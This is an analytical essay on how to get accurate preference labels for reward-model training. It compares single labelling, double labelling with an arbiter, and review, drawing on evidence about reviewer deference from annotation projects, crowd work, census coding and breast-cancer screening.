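Suppose the first labeller is wrong on a share e of the pairs and the reviewer, working alone, would be wrong on a share r. On the share d where she follows the first label, the final label is wrong as often as the first one. On the rest she uses her own judgement and is wrong as often as she would be alone. Together,

final error rate = de + (1 − d)r

With e = 0.20 and r = 0.10:

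| Following rate d | Errors copied from the first label | Reviewer's own errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

At d = 1, the developer has paid for a review that changes nothing. At d = 0, the result is the same as if the reviewer had labelled every pair alone, so the first label is useful only if it saves her time or helps her notice something she would have missed. By this formula, review leaves at least 10% of labels wrong, which is the reviewer's own error rate. Two independent labellers and an arbiter with the same error rates left 7.2% wrong, or 11.0% when the labellers' errors had a correlation of 0.3.

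The formula holds even if the two people tend to err on the same pairs. But it assumes that the reviewer follows wrong labels as readily as right ones, and a written justification could change that.

### What a written justification can add

Take 100 pairs with the same error rates, and suppose the two people's errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong on 2 pairs, only the first labeller on 18, and only the reviewer on 8. The reviewer now goes by her own judgement unless a written reason changes her mind. If reading the reasons corrects her on half of the 8 pairs where only she would have been wrong, and never misleads her, the final error rate falls to 6%, compared with 7.2% for double labelling.

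A few bad reasons can cancel this gain. If they lead the reviewer to abandon the right answer on 4 of the 18 pairs where only the first labeller was wrong, the error rate returns to 10%.

A labeller's written reason is probably more likely to help a reviewer catch a mistake when she can check it. She can check a claim that a date is wrong or that a piece of code doesn't run, but not that response A "flows better", and a confident sentence about style may persuade her even when the label is a mistake. This part of the case for review is therefore more convincing for factual questions and code than for tone.

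### Correcting the Penn Treebank

The best-known evidence for correcting existing work comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English in which every word is tagged with its part of speech, such as "plural noun". A program assigned the tags and people corrected them. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) compared this method with tagging by hand in an experiment described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*.

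Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics worked on eight samples of 2,000 words. Each annotator tagged four samples by hand and then corrected the program's tags on four others.

| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Difference from a benchmark version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

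One text caused much of the disagreement among people correcting tags. It often used a symbol that stood in for formulas, and the guidelines didn't say how to tag it. Without that text, disagreement fell to 3.5%. The resulting 96.5% agreement is usually compared with 92.8% for tagging from scratch, but Marcus and colleagues didn't report a from-scratch figure without that text. Correction became standard practice, and later projects in German, French and Arabic adopted it.

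In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) caution that the agreement figures can partly reflect a shared starting point. Everyone who corrected a text began with the same tags, and any tag that two people left unchanged counted as agreement, even if neither had looked at it closely.

Showing reviewers the same first label can raise their agreement enough to hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose two reviewers see a first label that is wrong 20% of the time, and each would be wrong 10% of the time alone, with all errors unrelated. They agree on 82% of pairs if neither ever follows the label. If each follows it 80% of the time, agreement rises to 91%, but each reviewer's error rate also rises, from 10% to 18%.

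The accuracy result is harder to dismiss. The corrected tags differed from the benchmark on 4.0% of words, compared with 5.4% for the hand tags and 9.6% for the program's own tags. The error formula would have put the corrected tags between the other two. People and the program may have made different kinds of mistakes, so that a correct tag from the program sometimes prevented an annotator's error.

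But the experiment favoured correcting in several ways. The annotators had trained for fifteen hours on correcting and only six on tagging by hand. They always did the hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they made corrections. The program had trained on an older collection, the Brown Corpus, and the team built the benchmark by adapting and correcting that collection's tags. The benchmark and the program may therefore have shared some tagging patterns.

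The time saving may not carry over to preference pairs either. Labelling every word in a 2,000-word sample takes 2,000 small decisions, and someone correcting a mostly accurate program's output can leave most of them alone. With a preference pair there is only one decision, and much of the work is reading the two responses, which a careful reviewer also has to do. A labeller's note about a wrong date may save her some searching, but she still has to check whether the other response contains something worse.

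A reviewer can go faster by reading less closely. When Marcus and colleagues moved on to marking the grammatical structure of sentences, they planned for people correcting a program's output to average 750 words an hour. Experienced annotators could proofread already corrected text at about 4,000 words an hour. At that speed they caught gross errors but had no time to check finer points, such as which part of a sentence each prepositional phrase belonged to.

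*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a more recent experiment in which 410 crowd-workers did subjective labelling tasks and some of the workers saw suggestions from a language model. Those workers were no faster, although they often adopted the suggestions and felt more confident. Subjective tasks are closer to preference labelling than part-of-speech tagging is, but the first labels came from a model, and people may treat a colleague's label differently.

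### Review in crowd work

The argument for review is stronger when the work takes too long to do twice. *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a commercial system whose workers turned restaurant menus and other price lists into structured data. Voting on the answer was impractical because a single task could take hours, and two workers could format the same menu differently without either being wrong. Instead, one worker completed each task, a more experienced worker reviewed some of the results, and a senior reviewer checked some of those again. An average of 1.56 people worked on each task, and reviews generally took less time than the original work.

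To see whether review helped, two of the researchers compared versions of tasks from before and after a first review, without knowing which was which. They included only tasks where the review had changed more than 5% of the task. Of 71 usable tasks, 51 had improved, 7 had got worse and 13 showed no clear difference, so when these reviewers made substantial changes, they usually improved the task. The sample leaves out tasks they approved with few or no changes, so it doesn't measure the errors they let stand.

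The second reviews offer some indirect evidence on those errors. Among 39,180 tasks that were reviewed twice, Haas and colleagues compared the fifth that first reviewers changed most with the fifth that second reviewers changed most. The two groups overlapped by about 25%, against 20% expected by chance, so second reviewers made many of their corrections on tasks that first reviewers had largely left alone. The researchers suggest that senior reviewers may be more skilled or that first reviewers' attention may lapse, but deference to the original worker would produce the same pattern.

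Reviewing every pair takes an expert less time than labelling them all herself, provided checking is quicker than labelling, but it can take more time than arbitration. In the earlier double-labelling example, the arbiter saw only 32 of every 100 pairs. An expert who reviews all 100 spends more time than that arbiter unless each check takes less than about a third as long as settling a dispute. To spend no more time than the arbiter, she probably has to review only some of the pairs.

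Haas and colleagues chose which tasks to review by training a model to predict how much a reviewer would change each one. The model used signs such as how long the worker had taken, the time of day and the worker's past results. With a budget of one review for every five tasks, choosing tasks this way and sending some of them for a second review caught 118% more errors than random spot checks. With two reviews for every five tasks, it caught 54% more. A preference project could use similar signs, though a single choice between two responses gives a model much less information than a long menu does.

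These figures count every line that a reviewer changed as an error caught. A model trained on such data learns to find the mistakes that reviewers correct. If the reviewers all overlook the same kind of mistake, the model won't learn to send them tasks that contain it.

Reviewers in this system also taught workers. They could return a task with comments for the worker to fix, and they reviewed everything a new worker did for the first four weeks. The company paid reviewers by the hour so that they would take time over this feedback. If similar feedback cut a preference labeller's error rate from 20% to 12%, the final error rate for a reviewer who follows half the time would fall from 15% to 11%. However, Haas and colleagues don't report how much the feedback improved later work, and a reviewer who favours long answers could teach that preference to everyone she corrects.

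Workers could also explain themselves in comments, for instance by noting that a website had no menu. The researchers didn't measure whether these simple written justifications led to better reviews.

### Using what is known about both people

A developer can also get more from a review by accounting for who did the work and who checked it. In *Statistical Quality Estimation for General Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Baba and Kashima (2013) modelled tasks such as logo design and translation, in which "authors" produce something and "reviewers" grade it. Their model treats the quality of each piece as the author's usual ability plus some variation from task to task. It treats the reviewer's impression as the true quality plus her own leniency or harshness and some noise, and converts that impression into a grade.

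Suppose a reviewer who usually grades half a point too high gives a translation 4 out of 5. Her corrected grade is 3.5. If the translator's work averages 2.5, and we trust that average and the corrected grade equally, the best estimate of the translation's quality is 3.0. The full model estimates the abilities, biases and reliabilities from the grades themselves, much as Dawid and Skene estimated error rates without an answer key.

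In most tests, the model's estimates were better than those from majority voting and from a version of Dawid and Skene's method. It improved on both methods even with one reviewer per item. Majority voting did better on one measure for translation, where most reviewers were reliable. Baba and Kashima had no true quality scores to test against, so they used the majority vote of many reviewers as the standard. A bias that most reviewers shared would have affected that standard too.

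Their reviewers graded the work and did not correct it, but the idea carries over to preference pairs. An approved label deserves less trust if the labeller is usually wrong on 30% of pairs than if they are wrong on 10%, particularly when the reviewer approves nearly everything. *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* (Baba, 2018) describes a later version in which reviewers compare two outputs and vote for the better one. Comparisons can pick up small differences in quality, and reviewers don't have to keep their grading standards steady over time. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this version doesn't suit matters of taste.

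### Estimating how often reviewers follow

None of these studies measured d. A developer can estimate it by hiding the first label from reviewers on a random half of the pairs and showing it on the other half. On the hidden half, she counts how often the reviewer's choice differs from the first label. On the other half, she counts how often the reviewer overturns it. The overturn rate is just the share of labels she doesn't approve, so rearranging the earlier formula for the approval rate gives

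d = 1 − (overturn rate when shown / disagreement rate when hidden)

If reviewers overturn 9% of the labels they see but disagree with 24% of the labels hidden from them, then d = 1 − 0.09/0.24 = 0.625, meaning they accept five of every eight labels they would not have chosen. The estimate needs a fairly large sample because it is based on a ratio of two uncertain rates. With 500 pairs in each half, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.73.

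The two halves must have similar pairs, first labels and reviewers, which random assignment should provide. The reviewers also need the same guidelines and must be equally skilled at the task in both halves. If they are used to reviewing and make more mistakes when they choose for themselves, the disagreement rate and d will both be too high.

Using this estimate in the error formula also assumes that reviewers follow right and wrong labels equally often. In the example where written reasons cut the error rate to 6%, the reviewer would disagree with 26 of 100 hidden labels and overturn 22 of 100 visible ones. The estimate of d would then be 0.15, and the formula would give an error rate of 11.5%, nearly twice the true figure. If reviewers followed wrong labels more often than right ones, the formula would underestimate the error rate. A developer who has some pairs with trustworthy answers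 can check the assumption by estimating d separately for right and wrong first labels.

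## The case for more pairs, and the case for keeping disagreement

Double labelling and review both add a second judgement to a pair that already has a label. Some researchers would use that judgement to label a new pair instead, because a model trained on thousands of examples can average out many individual mistakes. Others object to settling disagreements at all, because a label that records only the winner doesn't show how many people preferred the other response.

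### A budget of 20,000 judgements

Suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 judgements. She can collect one label on each of 20,000 pairs, or use two labellers and an arbiter and finish with 8,000 to 9,000 pairs. Double labelling leaves fewer wrong labels, but single labelling covers more than twice as many prompts and responses.

To compare the two datasets, we need to know how much damage a wrong label does. Assume that errors are random flips, equally likely in either direction. If labellers are wrong on 20% of pairs, then 80 of every 100 labels point the right way and 20 point the wrong way. The wrong labels cancel 20 of the right ones, so the pattern that the reward model has to learn shows up at 60% of its full strength. Averaging reduces random noise only with the square root of the number of pairs, so it takes 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many pairs to make up for the weaker pattern. This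 gives a rough measure:

useful signal = pairs × (1 − 2 × error rate)²

We can read the result as the number of perfectly labelled pairs that would teach the model about as much. The table gives this number for 20,000 judgements, using the earlier formula for the error rate after double labelling. We assume that the two labellers' errors are unrelated and that an arbitration costs the same as a label.

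| Labellers' error rate | One label per pair | Two labels, arbiter wrong on 10% of disputes | Two labels, arbiter no better than the labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,800 | 8,180 | 8,180 |
| 20% | 7,200 | 6,320 | 5,410 |
| 30% | 3,200 | 4,480 | 2,670 |

When labellers have an error rate of 20%, the budget buys about 8,620 double-labelled pairs, of which 7.2% have the wrong label. Their useful signal is 6,320, which is less than single labelling provides. At 30%, double labelling provides more, because the arbiter holds the final error rate to 13.2%, while single labelling keeps only 16% of the signal that perfect labels would give. The two approaches provide equal signal at an error rate of about 23%.

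The reversal depends on the arbiter's accuracy. If she is no more accurate than the labellers, she only adds a third vote, and single labelling is better at every error rate. A more accurate arbiter will usually cost more. With labellers who are wrong 30% of the time, double labelling remains better until an arbitration costs about 3.3 times as much as a label. If accurate people cost no more than anyone else, the developer should have them label everything, which gives a useful signal of 12,800.

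Review gives a similar result. If a review costs as much as a label, the same budget buys 10,000 reviewed pairs. With labellers who are wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer who would be wrong 10% of the time working alone, the useful signal is 6,400 if she never follows the first label and 4,900 if she follows it half the time. Both are below the 7,200 from single labelling. If the labellers are wrong 30% of the time, the figures are 6,400 and 3,600, both above the 3,200 from single labelling.

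### Experiments with single and repeated labels

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make the case for labelling each example once. They prove an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do than the best model of its type. For a fixed total number of labels, with r labels on each example, that limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where β measures how much doubt about the right answer remains after r labels. A second label multiplies the top of the fraction by 1.41, so it helps only if it removes enough doubt. For workers who are wrong 10% of the time, the expression rises from 1.56 with one label to 1.81 with two, which means that the second label does harm. For workers who are wrong 30% of the time, it falls from 6.25 to 5.13. Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per example is best when workers are right at least 82.5%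 of the time. The calculation compares upper limits, however, and the models' actual errors could follow a different order.

In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, one label per item was best even with much less accurate workers, partly because of how they estimated each worker's reliability. With only one label per item, Dawid and Skene's method rates every worker as perfect, because workers never contradict each other. Khetan and colleagues instead train a model on the raw labels and compare each worker's labels with the model's predictions. They then retrain the model, giving less weight to workers who often disagree with it.

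They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, using simulated workers, about a fifth of whom always knew the answer while the rest guessed. When the researchers weighted labels by Dawid and Skene's method, models improved as the number of labels per photograph rose from one to five. With the new method, the best model came from labelling as many photographs as possible, each only once. They found the same with real crowd-workers' labels of the objects in photographs, on a budget of 35,000 annotations.

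The result holds only if new examples cost almost nothing, each worker labels many of them, and the model can learn the right answers despite the errors. The last condition is doubtful for preference pairs if most labellers favour longer responses, because the model would then learn that preference and, like Dawid and Skene's method, give less weight to a labeller who does not share it.

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) starts with projects where preparing an example costs more than labelling it. For example, before anyone can label whether a photograph shows a storefront, someone must take the photograph. Adding a new example means paying for both preparation and a label, while relabelling an old one means paying only for the label. Sheng and colleagues added simulated errors to 12 datasets with yes-or-no answers and trained decision trees on them. Repeated labelling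 produced better models in some cases but not all. When labels were noisy, it could be worthwhile even if preparing new examples was free. When preparation had a cost, even simply labelling everything several times could give a considerable advantage.

Preparation costs also matter in our budget example. If labellers are wrong 20% of the time, double labelling becomes better than single labelling once preparing a new pair costs more than about 28% as much as a judgement. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label reported for Skywork-Reward-V2, that threshold is between 3 and 19 cents. A language model can probably write two responses for less, so a project with plenty of prompts has reason to label each pair once, though a project that pays specialists to write prompts may not.

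Sheng and colleagues also show that extra votes help most when labellers are moderately unreliable. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the vote is right 97% of the time, and adding more labellers helps little. Unequal skill reduces the benefit. By their formula, labellers who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time produce a majority vote that is right 90.2% of the time, so the two weaker labellers add almost nothing to the best one.

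Choosing which examples to label again generally worked better than relabelling everything. An example with two conflicting labels needs another label more than one with a dozen identical labels does. Arbitration follows this principle, but only after two annotators have labelled every pair. To use fewer labels, a project could label every pair once, train a reward model and collect a second label only where the model's prediction differs from the first label.

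More recent work also supports a reversal at high error rates. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of error to the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the errors increased, relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones. They became interested in the problem through comparing poker hands, a task that resembles preference labelling more closely. The same two hands can have a different winner each time, because the result depends partly on cards nobody has yet seen. Among other things, they suggest starting training with few labels per example and collecting more per example later.

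None of these three papers trained a reward model on preference pairs, and their simulated errors mostly left out the habits that labellers share. The useful-signal measure doesn't account for these habits either. If labellers choose the longer response whether or not it is better, their errors all favour length and don't cancel out. Training on another 10,000 pairs from the same people would strengthen the model's bias towards longer responses. An arbiter who resists that bias can at least correct some of the disputed labels.

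The measure also applies only to training data. In a test set with 20% random flips, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would score 74%, and one that is right on 80% would score 68%. The better model still scores higher, so more pairs can help a developer choose between two models, but neither score shows the model's true accuracy. Pairs with known answers, which projects use to check individual labellers, must each be right. A wrong answer counts against every labeller who gets the pair right, so a second judgement is easier to justify on those pairs than on ordinary training data.

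### Who may settle a disagreement

All of these calculations assume that each pair has a right answer. Coyne argues that this depends on whether the developer wants labellers to extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or exercise some authority of their own. He writes mainly about designers who overrule labellers, but the same reasoning limits what an arbiter may do.

Coyne's main example of labellers who extend the designers' judgement is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labellers partly for agreement with the researchers. An arbiter on such a project acts for the designers, so she can overrule both labellers even when they agree, if she knows what the designers want. Coyne thinks this arrangement suits questions of style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral.

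When labels are evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, the arbiter's ruling deserves weight only because she knows more or can check more. If two competent labellers agree with each other and disagree with her, she has a reason to doubt her ruling. When labels are evidence of what a community thinks, a split vote may be what the developer needs to know. If 60% of people find a response offensive and the arbiter simply labels it offensive, the developer doesn't learn that 40% disagreed. Coyne recommends passing on the share of votes in such cases.

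According to Coyne, labellers have authority only as a representative group to which the designers have agreed to defer. A single labeller has none, and by the same reasoning neither does a single arbiter. Coyne would have such a group decide, for example, whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Groups usually decide by majority vote, although he notes that some philosophers doubt whether such a vote binds the minority.

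A developer cannot consistently treat labellers as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with the company. Coyne warns that a company that does both may appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping most of the control. An arbiter who applies company guidelines to a supposedly representative vote creates the same problem.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences covering machine learning, language technology and the social effects of computing. They object mainly that majority voting treats minority views as noise, especially when people judge toxicity or safety. In one study they cite, students labelled tweets by vulnerable people in Chicago and consistently saw less aggression than members of the community did, so a vote dominated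 by students would have recorded the students' view as the truth.

Munir and colleagues cite a system that lets a developer choose the make-up of a "jury" of annotators, and a different jury changed 14% of toxicity classifications. They also report that workers who fear losing pay try to guess what the client wants. This weakens the case for independent double labelling, because two people who never see each other's answers may agree only because both are guessing what the same client wants.

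The review groups recurring themes and does not estimate how often voting or arbitration discards a legitimate view. Many of its examples concern toxicity, safety and identity, where people's backgrounds probably matter more than they do in judging whether code runs. Even Munir and colleagues want some disputes settled. They recommend giving experts from the affected community a final veto over automated labels. For hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement can reach 71%, they favour discussion among local experts. They object largely to who decides and to what the dataset leaves out afterwards.

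### Asking people to judge their own labels again

Keeping every disagreement would also keep the slips. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to remove the slips without letting anyone overrule another annotator. In their study of sentence pairs, described earlier, a label counted as an error only if the annotators who had given it rejected their own explanations for it in the second round.

In one pair, the first sentence says that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true, because it gives no maximum price. A third thought that the second sentence followed from the first, and a fourth thought that it contradicted the first, since the price was in cents. Both the third and fourth annotators later rejected their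 own explanations. Yet two colleagues approved the fourth annotator's explanation, so a rule based on colleagues' approval would have kept the contradiction label even though the annotator who chose it had abandoned it.

Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations. The number of distinct labels fell from 878 to 749, so 129 counted as errors. The 188 items that the paper describes as containing errors must include some where one annotator withdrew an explanation but another explanation still supported the label. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Many items still had more than one label, though the average fell from 1.76 to 1.50 per item. Errors explained part of the disagreement, but a good deal of it remained after annotators reviewed their explanations.

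If Weber-Genzel and colleagues had instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators approved, agreement would have risen to 0.69 and the average would have fallen to 1.28 labels per item. Some of the additional explanations removed could be mistakes that the annotators who wrote them didn't recognise, and others could be minority readings that the other annotators didn't share.

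The same procedure could work for preference pairs. The hurried labeller who chose the vague answer about the sky would probably withdraw that choice, while people who disagreed about the necklace answers would probably keep theirs. But an annotator won't withdraw a wrong choice that she still believes is right, and her colleagues' explanations may sway her even if they are anonymous. The second round also adds more than half to the labelling time, since each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

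### Labels that people would not repeat

A person may also disagree with a colleague without having a settled view to preserve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who gave different answers to the same question. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to the lack of a real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These shares cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how often people give ratings without a settled preference.

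Ratings were similarly unstable in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If their answers were mostly noise, a project that kept them as a legitimate point of view would have understated how harmful people find these prompts.

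I would be cautious about reading the 18.6% as a share of corrected errors, because nobody had independent answers showing which verdicts were right. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have partly selected for strict raters. It could also have removed people who really see less harm. The ratings were of single prompts, so they depend on how each person uses the scale. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose the same response from a pair both times. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators improves a reward model.

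Their basic check is easy to apply to preference pairs, though. A developer can show labellers some pairs twice, several weeks apart, because a labeller who remembers her first answer will look more consistent than she is. Suppose each labeller picks the response she doesn't usually prefer 10% of the time, at random. She will then contradict herself on 18% of repeated pairs, and two people with identical tastes will disagree just as often. If two such labellers disagree on 24% of pairs, their settled preferences differ on only about 9%. Most of the disagreement would be noise, and there would be little reason to preserve it.

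### Turning disagreement into a training target

Some disagreements come from mistakes, and recording the votes doesn't correct them. If three of five labellers miss an invented date and choose the response that contains it, the 3–2 split still favours that response. Someone who looks up the date can correct the label.

Even on matters of taste, a developer has to turn the votes into something that a reward model can learn from. One option is to train on the share of votes. If a share s of people prefer A, and the model gives A a probability P of winning, the loss becomes

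−s × ln P − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)

which is smallest when P equals s. If 60% of people prefer A, the model learns a probability of 0.6, or a score difference of 0.41. For software that accepts only one label at a time, Sheng and colleagues suggest making a copy of the example for each different label and giving each copy a weight.

Single labels can produce the same result. If a project asks one randomly chosen person about each of 100 similar pairs, about 60 labels will favour A, and the model will again learn a probability near 0.6. The dataset won't show which pairs divide people, but it will preserve the overall split. A developer who wants to know what the public likes therefore has another reason to collect more pairs.

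Double labelling exaggerates the majority. Two randomly chosen people both pick A on 36% of these pairs, both pick B on 16% and disagree on 48%. The final labels then depend on what the project does with the disagreements:

| Treatment of disputed pairs | Share of final labels favouring A |
|---|---|
| Arbiter chosen at random from the same public | 65% |
| Drop the pair | 69% |
| Arbiter whose guidelines always favour A | 84% |

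Dropping the disputed pairs doubles the score difference that the model learns, from 0.41 to 0.81, although nobody's preferences have become any stronger.

Training on vote shares avoids this distortion, but it still gives each response a single score. A model trained to seek higher scores will lean towards A whether 60% or 90% of people prefer it. Coyne points out that any single reward signal weights the values behind it, whether or not the designers chose those weights. He would collect separate labels for separate questions, so that an arbiter could settle the date while the vote on tone stayed split. The developer would still have to decide how much a correct date should count against a tone that most people prefer, and Coyne would again ask whether the designers, people with relevant knowledge or the public should make that decision.

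## Do reviewers follow the first label?

The number of errors a review removes depends heavily on d, the rate at which reviewers follow the first label. Researchers have measured d, or something close to it, in survey coding, cancer screening, grammatical annotation and crowd work. In most of these settings reviewers followed the first label to some extent, but the rate varied from almost zero to well over a third.

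### Checking codes in censuses and surveys

When a census asks people for their occupation, they answer in their own words, and a clerk called a coder picks the matching code from a long list. Coding the 1970 Swedish census took more than 300 person-years, and 13.5% of its occupation codes were still wrong after verification (Lyberg 1986, *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*).

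Statistical offices have a second coder check the first coder's code for an item. Survey statisticians call this dependent verification if the second coder can see that code, as in a review, and independent verification if she codes the item without seeing the first code.

Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, 2012) found in their own experiments that coders who checked existing codes missed at least 50% of the errors. People who checked lists of the homes in an area did better, but they added only 81% of the homes that were missing from the lists.

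A checker who misses an error has not necessarily followed the first coder, because she might have made the same mistake by herself. If she would have repeated a share m of the errors when working alone, then

share of errors missed = d + (1 − d)m

If reviewers miss half of the errors and m is 20%, d is 0.375. In occupation coding, m is probably small, because the list offers many wrong codes and two coders will not often pick the same one by chance. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so a reviewer who misjudges a pair that the first labeller got wrong always repeats the error. If half of the errors in a set of preference labels survived a review, d could be 0.5, or it could be 0 if the reviewer would have got half of those pairs wrong without seeing the first label.

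Some of the missed errors may also have been differences of judgement. Lyberg notes that experts can disagree considerably about the right code, so researchers often define the true code as the one that most experts choose. In the evaluation of the 1970 census, five experts coded the same items twice. Lyberg found it disturbing how often they contradicted themselves, because the same experts had supplied the codes treated as correct. A checker who leaves a doubtful code unchanged may simply agree with it.

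The US National Center for Health Statistics stopped using dependent verification for the causes of death on death certificates, starting with the 1970 data. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, explain that dependent verifiers tend to lean towards the original coder's work, which makes their error counts less accurate. Under the new system, one coder finished a batch of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates, and two others then coded a tenth of it without seeing the first coder's codes. A computer compared the three sets and treated a code as correct if at least two coders had entered it. If the first coder's error rate was above 5%, a fourth coder redid the whole batch.

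Lyberg and colleagues acknowledge that independent verification costs more, is harder to organise and has errors of its own. Hoping to design better dependent checks, they proposed four psychological principles to explain why checkers miss so much. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same principles to people who check suggestions from AI.

According to the first principle, people try to save mental effort. Approving a label takes a reviewer less thought than comparing two long responses. People also rely on rules of thumb, so a reviewer who found nothing wrong with the first twenty labels may barely check the next one. People's feelings about a source can override their reasoning, for instance if the first labeller is a friend or has a reputation for being careful. Finally, people expect to find logic in what they see. A reviewer who sees B marked as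 better assumes there was a reason for the choice, and if the two responses are close in quality, she will probably find a reason to prefer B.

Saving effort and trusting a colleague lead mainly to deference. Looking for the logic behind a label is closer to anchoring.

### Second readers in breast screening

English breast-screening centres offer a much larger test. Two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader can normally see the first reader's decision, but the software can hide it by showing only the word "Entered". When the two disagree, a third reader or a small group settles the case. Blinded reading is therefore independent double labelling with an arbiter, while unblinded reading is a review in which any change the reviewer makes goes to an arbiter.

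*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women. The table gives the estimated chance that the second reader recalls a woman of average age at her first screening.

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, blinded | Second reader recalls, not blinded |
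|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Across all screenings, blinded second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls, and those who could see the decision disagreed with 33.0%. The estimator from the discussion of review gives

d = 1 − 33.0/38.6 = 0.15

so second readers let stand about one in seven of the recalls that they would have rejected by themselves. The modelled figures in the table give a similar value, 0.16. After a decision not to recall, d is practically zero.

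An average over all women would have hidden this difference, because the first reader recalls only one woman in twenty. The readers disagreed on 3.57% of all cases with blinding and 3.37% without, a d of only 0.06.

Second readers may have followed recalls and not the other decisions for two reasons. First, a reader who clears a woman whom a colleague has recalled may be overlooking a cancer, so agreeing feels safer. Second, a recall suggests that there is something on the image to find, while a decision not to recall gives the second reader very little information, because readers expect that decision for about 95% of women. Following a recall could therefore be useful if it led the second reader to a tumour she had missed.

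The outcomes do not suggest that following the first reader was often useful. Centres recalled 4.16% of women after arbitration without blinding, compared with 3.96% with blinding. But they found cancer in 0.86% of women without blinding and 0.88% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the women recalled, 20.6% had cancer without blinding and 22.1% with it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that when the second reader copies a recall, there is no disagreement to send the case to arbitration, where others might have cleared the woman.

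However, blinding was not randomly assigned. Most centres used one arrangement for nearly all their cases, and centres that chose blinding may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though the second reader had not yet made a decision they could copy. First readers may have behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres may have had different readers or patients.

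Cooper and colleagues allowed for differences between centres and readers in their models. They also found a similar effect of blinding on overall recall in the six centres that used both arrangements, which screened 179,573 of the women. The lower row of the table shows that second readers in blinded centres did not recall fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared. This is further evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that these readers were just more reluctant to recall anyone. The estimate of 0.15 probably reflects some real influence, though its exact size is uncertain.

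An earlier Dutch study, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, points to following in the other direction, on decisions not to recall. The Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader chose to, so copying the first reader could affect the outcome only when the first reader had decided not to recall. The programme caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 75.5% when she was not. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, second readers must have let some decisions not to recall stand against their own judgement.

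The rule for settling disagreements may explain the contrast. An English reader who wanted to recall a woman against a colleague's decision could only send the case to arbitration, whereas a Dutch reader could send the woman for tests without anyone else's agreement. A reviewer of preference pairs is like the Dutch reader, because nobody checks the decision to change a label.

### Experience and the order of readers

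The reviewer's standing relative to the first labeller seems to matter as well. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 screenings in the north-east of Scotland, where the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it, and can see whose it is. The 11 readers had between 1 and 20 years of experience and formed 81 pairings, with the two possible reading orders for any two readers counted separately.

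Agreement within the pairings ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to one of 0.96. It was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. The correlation between kappa and the second reader's extra years of experience was −0.40.

If readers had judged independently, the order should not have mattered, because kappa between two people is the same whichever of them goes first. Two experienced readers might agree more than two beginners, but a beginner and an expert should agree equally well in either order. The effect of order therefore suggests that less experienced readers were following their seniors' opinions.

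The evidence is weaker than the number of screenings suggests. The records do not show when a second reader looked at the first opinion. The 81 pairings are all drawn from the same 11 people. A correlation of −0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in agreement. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but their estimates were very noisy for pairings that had read few mammograms.

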